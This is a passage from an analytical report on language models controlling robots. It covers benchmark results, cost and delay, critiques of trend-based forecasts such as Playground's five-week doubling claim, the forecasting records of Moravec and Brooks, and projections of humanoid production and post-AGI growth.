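AMP1's score may be close to the highest that RoboLab-120 allows. Bagherieh and colleagues traced 121 of AMP1's 173 failures with Gemini to the benchmark, either because an object was too large or heavy for a normal grasp or because the scoring program rejected a correct result. Better models will therefore barely raise this score.

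Apple's team also tested AMP1 on real arms, with nine trials of each of 12 tasks. With Opus 5.5, AMP1 succeeded in 104 of 108 trials (96%), compared with 45% for the dedicated policy FLUX 3 Action and 28% for π0.5. However, AMP1 could restart the arm if a collision stopped it, whereas the other policies' trials ended at that point. Without that advantage, AMP1 succeeded in 87% of trials, which is the fairer comparison.

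The choice of tasks also favoured a model that can reason. One instruction was to put away all the tools except the hammer, and another required remembering which cup covered a yellow cube. On the simpler task of putting a cube and a banana in a bowl, all three systems succeeded every time, but AMP1 took 182 seconds on average, compared with 26 for π0.5 and 30 for FLUX.

Some of AMP1's solutions would be hard to obtain from demonstrations. In one trial, the robot had to put a bowl on a plate, but the bowl lay upside down on a bin and was too wide to grasp. AMP1 dragged the plate up against the bin, then pushed the bowl off the edge so that it landed on the plate.

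### Tasks that remain difficult

Precise movements are still a weakness. On RoboDojo, Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts at tasks that test memory but only 4% of those that test precision. Hy-Embodied-0.5, a dedicated policy, scored 8% on precision, despite a much lower overall score. In a test with a cheap real arm, Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026).

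Galbot's experiments suggest that a learned policy can supply some of the missing skill. The table gives success rates for the arms and, for the hands, average scores out of 100 that include partial credit.

| Test | π0.5 alone | Astra alone | Astra supervising π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, 10 RoboDojo tasks | 16% | 26% | 48% |
| One arm, 10 RoboLab tasks | 36% | 98% | 92% |
| Multi-fingered hands, 10 tasks | 44 | 17 | 62 |

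In the test with hands, Astra overrode the policy in only 12% of the steps, for example after the robot had dropped an object. Supervision helped when the policy had trained on the tasks and the movements required careful coordination. On RoboLab's simple pick-and-place tasks, which π0.5 had not trained on, supervision did slightly worse than letting Astra work alone. Galbot calculated the 16% for π0.5 from published leaderboard results, reweighted to match its ten tasks. Every other figure in the table comes from 50 attempts, so the six-point difference on RoboLab could be due to chance, but the differences in the other two rows are much larger.

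Controlling a robot's whole body is even harder in some respects. When Galbot had Astra generate detailed leg and body movements for a robot on an obstacle course, the robot failed to reach the goal in all five attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduced AA-Robotics-Sim, which tests language models on a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands. A model practises each of ten tasks five times and keeps only the notes and code it has written. It then attempts the task in ten scenes with new rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

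The 61% average is a poor guide to how well the model does a particular task, because it combines tasks the model has mastered with others that no model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra made no mistakes in playing melodies on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting parts on a conveyor. But all the models tested put a total of only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put a single item of laundry in the washing machine.

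Models also do poorly on tasks that require searching. In *RoboQuest* (2026), robots had to look for, inspect and test objects. The best models, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in about 24% and 23% of attempts, and no model solved any of the searches in the dark.

### The model, the harness and practice

Bagherieh and colleagues compared 13 models on RoboLab-120, using the same harness (the software that connects a language model to a robot) for each. Success rates ranged from 12.8% for the weakest open model to 85.6% for Gemini 4 Argon. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 5.5 reached 83%, the smaller Haiku 5.5 52%, and the older Opus 4.5 35%.

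Adding ready-made routines for grasping and placing objects raised success by up to 17.6 points for weak models but lowered it by up to 7.5 points for the four strongest. The routines retried failed grasps without reporting what had gone wrong, so strong models could not correct the mistakes themselves.

The team concludes that the choice of model matters far more than any change to the harness. This holds for the changes it made to its own harness, but a comparison with Nvidia's study suggests that it doesn't hold more generally. On the same 30 tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 25% of attempts in Astranomy and 85% in AMP1. GPT-6 Astra's scores on RoboLab-120 also range from 57% to 75%, depending on the set-up. A curve of the best score over time therefore reflects progress in both models and harnesses, and a company that connects a new model to an old harness may see little of the improvement.

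Practice can help as much as a better model. In another experiment on RoboDojo, Apple's team gave AMP1 a folder in which to save notes and code between attempts. It practised each task up to 48 times, learning only whether each attempt had succeeded. Its success rate in new scenes rose from 26% to 84%, compared with 69% for the best dedicated policy on the leaderboard. The 84% is somewhat inflated, because the team repeated the practice five times for each task and kept the folder that gave the best results in a separate set of scenes. The system also received a description of how the benchmark scored each task.

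Without repeated practice, AMP1 improved less but still learned lessons that carried over between tasks. After attempting each of the 42 tasks once, it succeeded in 58% of attempts. Most of that gain came from the first ten tasks, which raised success on the last twelve from 24% to 47% before the system had tried any of those twelve. Nie and colleagues proposed formulas for this kind of learning after deployment but had no data. Apple's results suggest diminishing returns, but they come from one random order of tasks, which is too little data to fit a curve.

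The saved notes can also help a different model. Haiku 5.5 reached 20% with notes from its own practice and 43% with notes written by Opus 5.5.

### The claim that progress doubles every five weeks

The company Playground combines robot benchmarks into a single rating, the Robot Intelligence Index. In November it announced that the leading system's advantage was doubling every five weeks, compared with every five months over the previous two years. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures this advantage against π0, Physical Intelligence's model from 2024. The rating works like those used in chess:

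odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark = 10^(rating difference / 400)

A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1. The odds double about every 120 points, since 400 × log₁₀(2) ≈ 120. One can approximately reconstruct the steep part of the curve from the ratings, odds and gains that Playground published.

| Leading system | Rating | Odds of outscoring π0 |
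|---|---|---|
| Best policy in late August | about 1,660 | 11 to 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | 1,734 | 17 to 1 |
| Leader just before Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,770 | 21 to 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | about 1,920 | 50 to 1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 2,051 | 104 to 1 |

Only six systems held the lead after the start of September, and four of them were close together at around 20 to 1. In the nine weeks after GPT-6 Astra appeared, the top rating rose by 36 points. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra then added 281 points in eight days. The five-week doubling time averages a long period with little change and two large jumps.

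The choice of dates therefore determines the result.

| Period | Doubling time of the odds |
|---|---|
| August 2025 to August 2026 | 9.5 months |
| The nine weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release | about 7 months |
| Since 1 September (Playground's fit) | 5 weeks |
| The eight days in November | 3.5 days |

A forecaster in early November would have seen progress slower than the two-year trend. The five-week figure depends mostly on the same two releases as the 3.5-day figure, which nobody would extrapolate. The index also records the highest rating so far, so the curve can flatten but can't fall.

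Even a reliable trend in these odds would not be a trend in success rates. Suppose one policy completes 2% of its tasks and another completes 1%. With enough trials, the first will almost always get the higher score, so its odds against the second could be 100 to 1 or more, even though it fails 98% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra has odds of about 100 to 1 against π0, but on the RoboDojo-RC benchmark, which uses real robots, the leading language model completes only about one in ten of the hardest tasks.

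Playground also published a figure that is easier to interpret, the share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks it has followed since January 2025, this share rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Progress did speed up in autumn 2026, but more than half of the tasks were still below the 80% standard, and most factories need a success rate far above that.

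If the odds kept doubling every five weeks for another year, they would grow about 1,350-fold, to roughly 140,000 to 1. Playground forecasts that at this pace the leader would complete about 90% of the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks, compared with about 25% at the slower two-year pace. The choice between the two forecasts depends largely on how much weight to give to eight days in November.

The forecast also requires converting ratings into success rates. Going from one success in ten to nine in ten multiplies the odds of success by 81, far less than 1,350. Playground must therefore be assuming some relationship between the two, which may change as the remaining tasks become harder. A model that improves only at tasks like the toy piano one will gain rating points but still fail to load a washing machine.

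### Why the newest models improved

One explanation is that general ability transfers to robots. Controlling a robot through code is partly a programming task, and Playground found a rank correlation of 0.81 between 21 language models' coding ability and their robot ratings (1 would mean that both measures rank the models in the same order). Stronger models also succeeded more often than weaker ones in Apple's harness, which fits this explanation.

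But the newest leaders are much better at controlling robots than their coding ability predicts. Playground fitted a line to 13 models released before October, and GPT-6.2 Astra was 382 points above it and Fable 5.2 was 190 points above it. Adding general intelligence scores to the fit made little difference. Coding alone also doesn't explain the differences in improvement between models. Gemini 4 Carbon gained only 70 rating points over Gemini 4 Argon despite a large improvement in coding, while GPT-6.2 Astra gained 317 over GPT-6 Astra with a small improvement in coding.

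Better spatial skill could account for some of that gap. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it showed three-dimensional models that Astra had made of a house, a circuit board and a car's transmission. Williams writes that these led people to wonder whether Astra could control robots. Apple's experiments also show that control depends heavily on images. Success fell from 76% to 37% when the controlling model received only a written description of the scene from a second copy of Opus 5.5. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested Astra on a real two-armed robot. Astra succeeded in 90% of attempts when it controlled the movements from camera images, but in only 25%, on an easier task, when it had to choose ready-made movements from text descriptions. Coding benchmarks hardly measure spatial skill, so a model could perform far above Playground's line without any training on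 robots.

Playground believes that AI companies are now training their models specifically to control robots. The companies have a motive to do so. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that OpenAI leased a large site for robotics in March and sharply increased its robotics hiring in September. This evidence is circumstantial, and Playground acknowledges that no one can identify the cause from public results.

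General ability and spatial skill can explain most of what happened in September, since several companies' models could control robots by then and the stronger ones generally did it better. The November jump is harder to explain. A good test would compare the new models on spatial puzzles unrelated to robots, and on robots and tasks that have never been public. If the models excel at both, robots will probably keep benefiting from general progress. If they excel only at familiar robot benchmarks, further gains will depend on how much robot training the companies do, and robot data will be a problem again.

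### Whether language models can bypass robot scaling laws

Amelia Michael, who writes the newsletter ameliakmichael, argued in August 2026, just before Astra appeared, that robot scaling laws might underestimate future progress. Michael started from the view that progress in the best language models had so far done little for robots. Robot policies typically contain a small, older vision-language model, such as the 3-billion-parameter model in π0. This model is already good enough to understand an instruction and recognise the objects on a table, so a better one does not necessarily improve the robot's movements.

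Above some level of ability, however, general models might control robots themselves, or make the larger decisions and leave the movements to a smaller policy. They might also build much more realistic simulations, extract usable movements from existing video, or invent better training methods. Each of these could reduce the need for new recordings. A curve fitted to teleoperation data would then predict progress poorly, because robots would be improving for reasons other than additional teleoperation data.

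Michael also gave reasons for doubt. Advanced robots may need data that can only be collected in the real world, which is slow and expensive. Coding agents had already become very useful in other fields without greatly speeding up robotics, which might be a sign of this need. Robot companies might also succeed with their existing approach before general models make a difference.

The argument about control held up well. Within weeks, a general model had overtaken every dedicated policy on the public RoboDojo leaderboard, and Galbot's supervised system worked much as Michael had imagined. The suggestion that language models would greatly improve robot training has less support so far. In the SimScale experiments, policies trained on Astra's own demonstrations almost always failed on the real robot, even though the demonstrations succeeded in simulation. ScaleVLA's results suggest that larger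 vision-language models help robot policies, which weakens Michael's claim that the existing ones were good enough.

The scaling laws would still hold if general language models bypassed them. A company that trains a policy on 20,000 hours of recordings can still use its curve to estimate what another 20,000 would add. But it can no longer use that curve to estimate when any robot, however it is trained, will be able to do the task, because a general language model could do the task first, and its progress does not depend on the company's data.

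### Delay and cost

A robot controlled by a large language model spends most of its time waiting. In Apple's successful real trials, the average attempt took 280 seconds, and the robot moved for 69 of them. Huxiu reports that Astra took 18.56 seconds to make a single decision in one test, while a station that loads parts on a BMW production line has 37 seconds for its whole cycle, not quite enough for two such decisions. In a different test, Astra put a pen in a holder, but it took four hours and cost $55.

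Delay matters most when the situation changes before the model can respond. AMP1 cannot revise a movement while the robot is carrying it out, so it would detect a slipping cup only afterwards. Delay is an even bigger problem for walking. In Galbot's obstacle-course test, 30 seconds of movement required 250 decisions averaging 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of waiting. The simulator kept the robot frozen during each decision, but a real robot would have fallen over during the first one. Zeyu Shen, a robotics researcher at Princeton quoted by Williams, doubts that Astra will "just take over everything", citing these delays and a robot's need for a local model in case its internet connection fails.

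On RoboDojo-RC, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a completed task costs about $115 in model use and takes 30 minutes, including failed attempts. A single attempt therefore costs about $11.50 and takes about three minutes. Playground's forecast of $12 and three minutes per completed task assumes only that nearly every attempt will succeed. Lower figures would require a cheaper or faster model.

Galbot's 50 RoboDojo attempts with Astra alone used 1.132 billion tokens, or about 23 million each. *RoboVerify* (2026) lists Astra's prices per million tokens as $1 for input that the system has recently processed, $10 for other input and $50 for output. Even if every token were charged at the lowest rate, each attempt would cost about $23 and, at a 26% success rate, each success would cost about $87. When Astra supervised π0.5, it used 625 million tokens and succeeded more often, so the minimum falls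 to about $26 per success.

A simpler interface can reduce costs substantially with little loss in success rate. In *RoboARCade* (2026), Astra succeeded in 49.8% of attempts with an elaborate interface, at $19.55 per success, and in 48.3% with a simpler one, at $7.56 per success. With the simpler interface, it still needed about 65 commands to the arm at 26 seconds each, or nearly half an hour.

Model prices are falling quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been dropping about 13-fold a year. If that applied to robots, the $11.50 attempt would cost about 90 cents after one year and 7 cents after two:

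cost after t years = $11.50 / 13^t

The estimate is based on questions with text answers, not robot tasks, and it describes the price of a fixed level of ability. Users who switch to each new leading model may pay as much as before but get better results. Cheap models are already useful for some tasks. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, succeeded in 65% of attempts on RoboLab-120 in Apple's harness. The price has had little time to fall for tasks where only the newest models succeed.

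Developers are also trying to call the model less often, because a lower price does not by itself make it respond faster. After two rounds of practice, saved code had halved the number of times AMP1 had to call its model. Bagherieh and colleagues suggest planning the next movement while the robot carries out the current one, and using recordings of successful attempts to train small, fast policies. A small policy could then run on the robot's own computer, with the language model available over the network when something goes wrong. Such a robot would depend on progress in both the language model and the small policy, because the small policy must still be reliable at every movement that cannot wait 18 seconds for help.

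## How forecasts drawn from such curves have fared

Forecasters of robot progress usually fit a trend to past values of some quantity, choose the level at which a robot becomes useful, and read off the date when the trend reaches that level. Playground did this with the odds of outscoring an older policy, and METR's driving trend gives a date in the same way.

Small changes in these choices can move the date by years. Suppose that a robot fails in 10% of attempts and that its failure rate halves every year. The rate will fall to 1% in 3.3 years and to 0.1% in 6.6 years, so a buyer who needs 99.9% reliability waits twice as long as one who needs 99%. If the failure rate actually halves every 18 months, the wait for 99.9% becomes ten years. And if the forecaster counted failures only with familiar objects, none of these dates applies to a kitchen that is new to the robot.

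### The record of other technologies

Researchers have tested extrapolation most thoroughly on costs, using hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. Nagy and colleagues did this for their 62 technologies, whose records span 10 to 39 years. They tested Wright's law, Moore's law, a formula in which cost depends on annual output, and several combinations of these. One combination of Wright's and Moore's laws fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that the team dropped it from the comparison.

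The choice among the remaining formulas mattered little, because forecasting errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's and Moore's laws usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them adds little assurance that a forecast is right.

Farmer and Lafond worked out how errors grow with time. In a simplified version of their formula, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

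K × √(τ + τ² / m)

where τ is the number of years ahead, m is the number of past yearly changes used to fit the trend, and K measures how much those changes vary from year to year. The first term under the root comes from random shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from getting the slope slightly wrong, an error that grows with every year of the forecast. For solar modules K was 0.15, which gives these typical errors:

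| Years ahead | Trend fitted to 5 yearly changes | Trend fitted to 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.3 |

A cost that has been falling by about 10% a year should fall to 37% of its present level in ten years. If that forecast is based on only five yearly changes, the typical range is 16% to 84% of the present level. Actual errors were larger than this range implies, because good years tend to cluster, as do bad ones. Unitree's humanoid costs for 2023 to 2025 provide only two yearly changes.

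Steeper trends are also less certain. Across the technologies Farmer and Lafond studied, K, the volatility of year-to-year changes, rose almost in proportion to the speed of improvement. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

None of this evidence comes from robots. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, of which 43 were chemicals and metals. The rest included memory chips, wind turbines, beer and electric cookers. The closest to a robot was probably the car. Nagy and colleagues used much the same database and accepted a technology only if its unit kept the same function throughout the record. A tonne of ethylene qualifies, but a humanoid sold in 2023 and one sold in 2026 may differ in size, strength and purpose.

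Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of the 66 technologies, including nuclear power, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They chose which to drop using the complete records, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Someone extrapolating the price of a robot today cannot know whether it would be among the 53 technologies they kept.

The hindcasts therefore give reasonable support to a forecast of gearbox prices, if the forecast has a wide margin of error. They give much less support to a forecast of when a robot will be able to load a dishwasher, because they concern the prices of products that already worked.

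### Moravec's forecasts from computing power

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, used the price of computing power to forecast what robots would be able to do. He began with the retina, which detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions a second.

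In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) predicted that cheap machines would provide this much computing power in the 2020s. He had earlier put the requirement at 10 trillion operations a second, based on the number of neurons instead of the brain's volume. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls expecting a $10,000 computer to reach that level by about 2020 or 2030. The tenfold difference between the two estimates shifts the date by only about five years if computing speed doubles every 18 months.

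The hardware arrived about when Moravec forecast it would. Nvidia rates its Jetson AGX Orin, a robot computer that sold for $1,999 before the 2026 price increases, at up to 275 trillion operations a second. These are simple, low-precision operations, so the comparison is rough, but the forecast was good even if it is off severalfold.

His forecasts of what robots would do with the hardware were much worse. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be robots as big as people, with mental abilities like a lizard's, that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Robots with human intelligence would follow by 2040. Robot vacuum cleaners did become common, but as small machines built for that one job. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain still listed taking out the garbage among the tasks that robots could do in the laboratory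 only with significant limits.

Moravec had some reason to expect robots' abilities to follow computing power. He recalls that robots began to drive long distances at speed in the 1990s, once workstations had become about 100 times faster than the computers he had used for decades. He also argued that the mechanical body was not the obstacle, because industrial arms were already good enough for manual work. The recent results with language models partly support him, since a better model can make the same arm far more capable. But his curve left out training data and the difficulty of handling objects, and faster chips neither provided the data nor removed the difficulty. Moravec wrote in *Robots, After All* (2003) that machines capable of autonomous manual work "finally seem within reach". His forecast of human-level robots in 2040 cannot be checked yet.

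### Promises of driverless cars

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. His latest review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), also covers 20 predictions about driverless cars that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen of those had come due by the end of 2025, some of them seven years earlier, and by Brooks's count none had come true.

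Two companies made more specific promises for 2025. In October, Tesla's chief executive said the company's Austin robotaxi service, which had started with 30 cars, would grow to 500 by the end of the year. In November he reduced this to a doubling of the fleet. He had also wanted the service to reach six more cities that year, including Phoenix, Miami and Houston, but Brooks reports that it was operating in none of the six when the year ended. Waymo had promised to add Austin and Atlanta, and it did.

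Waymo's promise was less risky because the company only had to do in two more cities what it already did in three. Tesla still had an employee in the front seat of its Austin taxis, so a fully driverless service required better technology as well as more cars. A company's record on promises to expand a working service is therefore a poor guide to whether it will keep its promises of new abilities.

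Brooks's count also depends on a strict definition of "driverless". Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for advice, which in his view is not what the industry promised. The difference mattered during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark traffic lights but asked for human confirmation so often that a backlog built up and stationary cars blocked streets. Even so, a passenger who rides across the city with nobody at the wheel could reasonably say that driverless taxis have arrived.

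### Where Brooks was wrong

By that passenger's definition, Brooks was too pessimistic. In 2018 he predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He later wrote that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than predicted. He did not score his prediction as a simple mistake, because of the remote staff and the cars' being less flexible than human drivers about where they stop.

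Where Brooks was wrong about robots, however, he was too optimistic. He had thought a laboratory might demonstrate a robot carrying a package from a van to the inside of a house as early as 2025, but nobody had. He concludes that his predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had found them very pessimistic.

The scorecard makes Brooks look more accurate than it should, because he gives most of his dates as "no earlier than". Such a prediction fails only if the event comes early, so it counts as correct even if the event never happens. In summer 2026, for instance, Brooks scored himself right in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* for saying that no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as getting out of bed and washing, before 2028. He added that the real date is much further away. These predictions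 were a good test of the claim that such robots were coming soon, but they are weak evidence that Brooks can tell when the robots will arrive.

In the same post he scored another prediction early, that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 largest US cities before 2028. Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

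### Forecasts that were too slow

In other parts of AI, forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A better guess would have been that whatever those leaders expected within six months would take 6 to 18 months.

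The errors were largest in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have done so in September 2026. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Most forecasters also expected the 80% time horizon for software tasks to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but models passed that mark in April.

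These questions concerned mathematics and programming, and others in the comparison concerned the use of AI at work and AI companies' revenue. None involved a physical task, so the results are weak evidence that forecasters are underestimating robots. They are better evidence about the language models that now control some robots, and someone who expects those models to improve slowly will probably underestimate those robots too.

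Todd identifies two mistakes that could easily recur with robots. After progress sped up in 2024, Todd's forecasts assumed a rate halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. Todd also had not appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who dismissed a robot's first few percent on a hard benchmark would repeat the second mistake. Playground's five-week doubling time could instead lead forecasters to overestimate progress, because it depends heavily on two model releases.

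Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on economic growth and employment by now. Those effects depend on how quickly people adopt a technology, and so will the spread of robots. The rule of thumb for AI leaders' promises would also have failed for driverless cars, since some of the promised dates passed seven years ago.

### Current forecasts for useful robots

The boldest forecasts for household robots come from the companies that make them. Brooks cites the head of a humanoid company who expects robots in 10% of US households by 2030. There are roughly 130 million US households, so that means about 13 million robots. For that to happen, a humanoid would soon have to be useful and safe enough for ordinary families to buy, and sales would then have to grow faster than those of any earlier product, including mobile phones.

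Playground bases its projection for the hardest RoboDojo-RC tasks on a measured trend in the best systems' ratings. The projection is about completing benchmark tasks, which is much easier than working unattended in a stranger's home. Both forecasts could therefore be wrong about households even if the best robots complete 90% of the benchmark tasks next year.

Brooks forecasts much slower progress. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", partly because he thinks developers are collecting the wrong data. In 2018 he predicted that a robot able to get around almost any US home, including its steps and clutter, would not go on sale before 2030 or become affordable before 2035. He now doubts even those dates, because no laboratory has demonstrated such a robot.

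Brooks bases his forecast on five decades in the field and on how slowly earlier inventions spread, not on a fitted curve. He also has experience of real homes, where a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots. He has a commercial interest, because his present company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots. His threshold, "pathetic", is too vague to score in 2036. A robot that could dress a child but not play the piano would be a huge advance, and Brooks allows that dexterity may improve markedly within the decade.

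Brooks's forecast allows for many useful machines. He expects successful "humanoids" to have wheels, and often simple grippers instead of five-fingered hands. Optimists who expect robots in factories before homes could accept much of this. They disagree with him mainly about how many jobs a robot can do without human-like hands.

### Forecasts of robot production

Denain and Rivière (2026) give the most detailed production forecasts in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, also written for Epoch AI. They estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that annual output was doubling every six months. Extending that trend gives about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Output of four-legged robots was doubling every ten months, and if humanoid output slowed to that rate, the 2031 figure would be only about 2.4 million.

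Denain and Rivière do not trust the six-month trend, because it starts from very few robots and because most buyers want them for research or publicity. But at least one company, Unitree, has kept up with it so far. Its cumulative output of humanoids doubled roughly every five months between September 2025 and August 2026.

The main scenario assumes that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand for them surges at the end of 2027. One of two estimates of how fast production could then grow is based on past emergencies. In the Second World War, for example, annual growth in US fighter production rose from 1.25-fold to 2.8-fold. Applying similar accelerations to humanoid robots gives 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

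The second method is based on what factories would need. Even with unlimited money, a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest part is the precision gearbox. The world makes about 3 million planetary gearboxes a year, and each humanoid needs six, so current production could supply at most 500,000 robots, even if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière expect gearbox production to expand, and conclude that 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

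Even in the plausible range, one year's production would be less than one robot for every ten US households. That range could be too high if robots need complicated hands. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other makers followed it, each robot could need at least three times as many gearboxes. But warehouse work and light manufacturing need less dexterity, and better software has often made up for simple hardware.

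The weakest part of the scenario is its starting point. Denain and Rivière assume that demand will surge at the end of 2027 to find out what would follow, but they do not predict it. If Brooks is right about dexterity, the surge will come later or be limited to simpler jobs. The scenario's production limits would still be useful, because they apply whenever the surge begins.

### An industrial explosion

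The most dramatic forecasts concern what happens once robots can build more robots. Binder (2026) argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year. The calculation uses US input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. If labour is free, growth depends mainly on how quickly factories and machines can produce more factories and machines. As an illustration, if $100 of equipment produces $69 of new equipment a year after replacing what wears out, and the owners continuously reinvest all of it, the stock doubles in a year. If they reinvest half, it takes two years.

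In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Binder argues that annual doubling holds even under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. This forecast comes from a model of growth rather than an extrapolated trend. It has no start date because the doubling begins only when AI can do people's mental work and robots can do their physical work. Binder also argues that raw materials would not be a hard limit and that competition would make it difficult for any country to choose slower growth.

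Production of a single good, such as fighter planes, has often grown faster than this. But wartime governments achieved that by converting car factories and redirecting workers and materials from other industries. A whole economy has no other industries to draw on, so wartime production is weak evidence that everything could double at once.

The assumption of free labour also requires more reliable robots than those now in use, because labour would not be free if people still had to deal with the robots' problems. Growth could still be very fast. If each unit of output needed only 1% as much human work as it does today, the present workforce could support 100 times the output. At one doubling a year, the economy would reach that limit in less than seven years, and further growth would then require more people or fewer robot failures.
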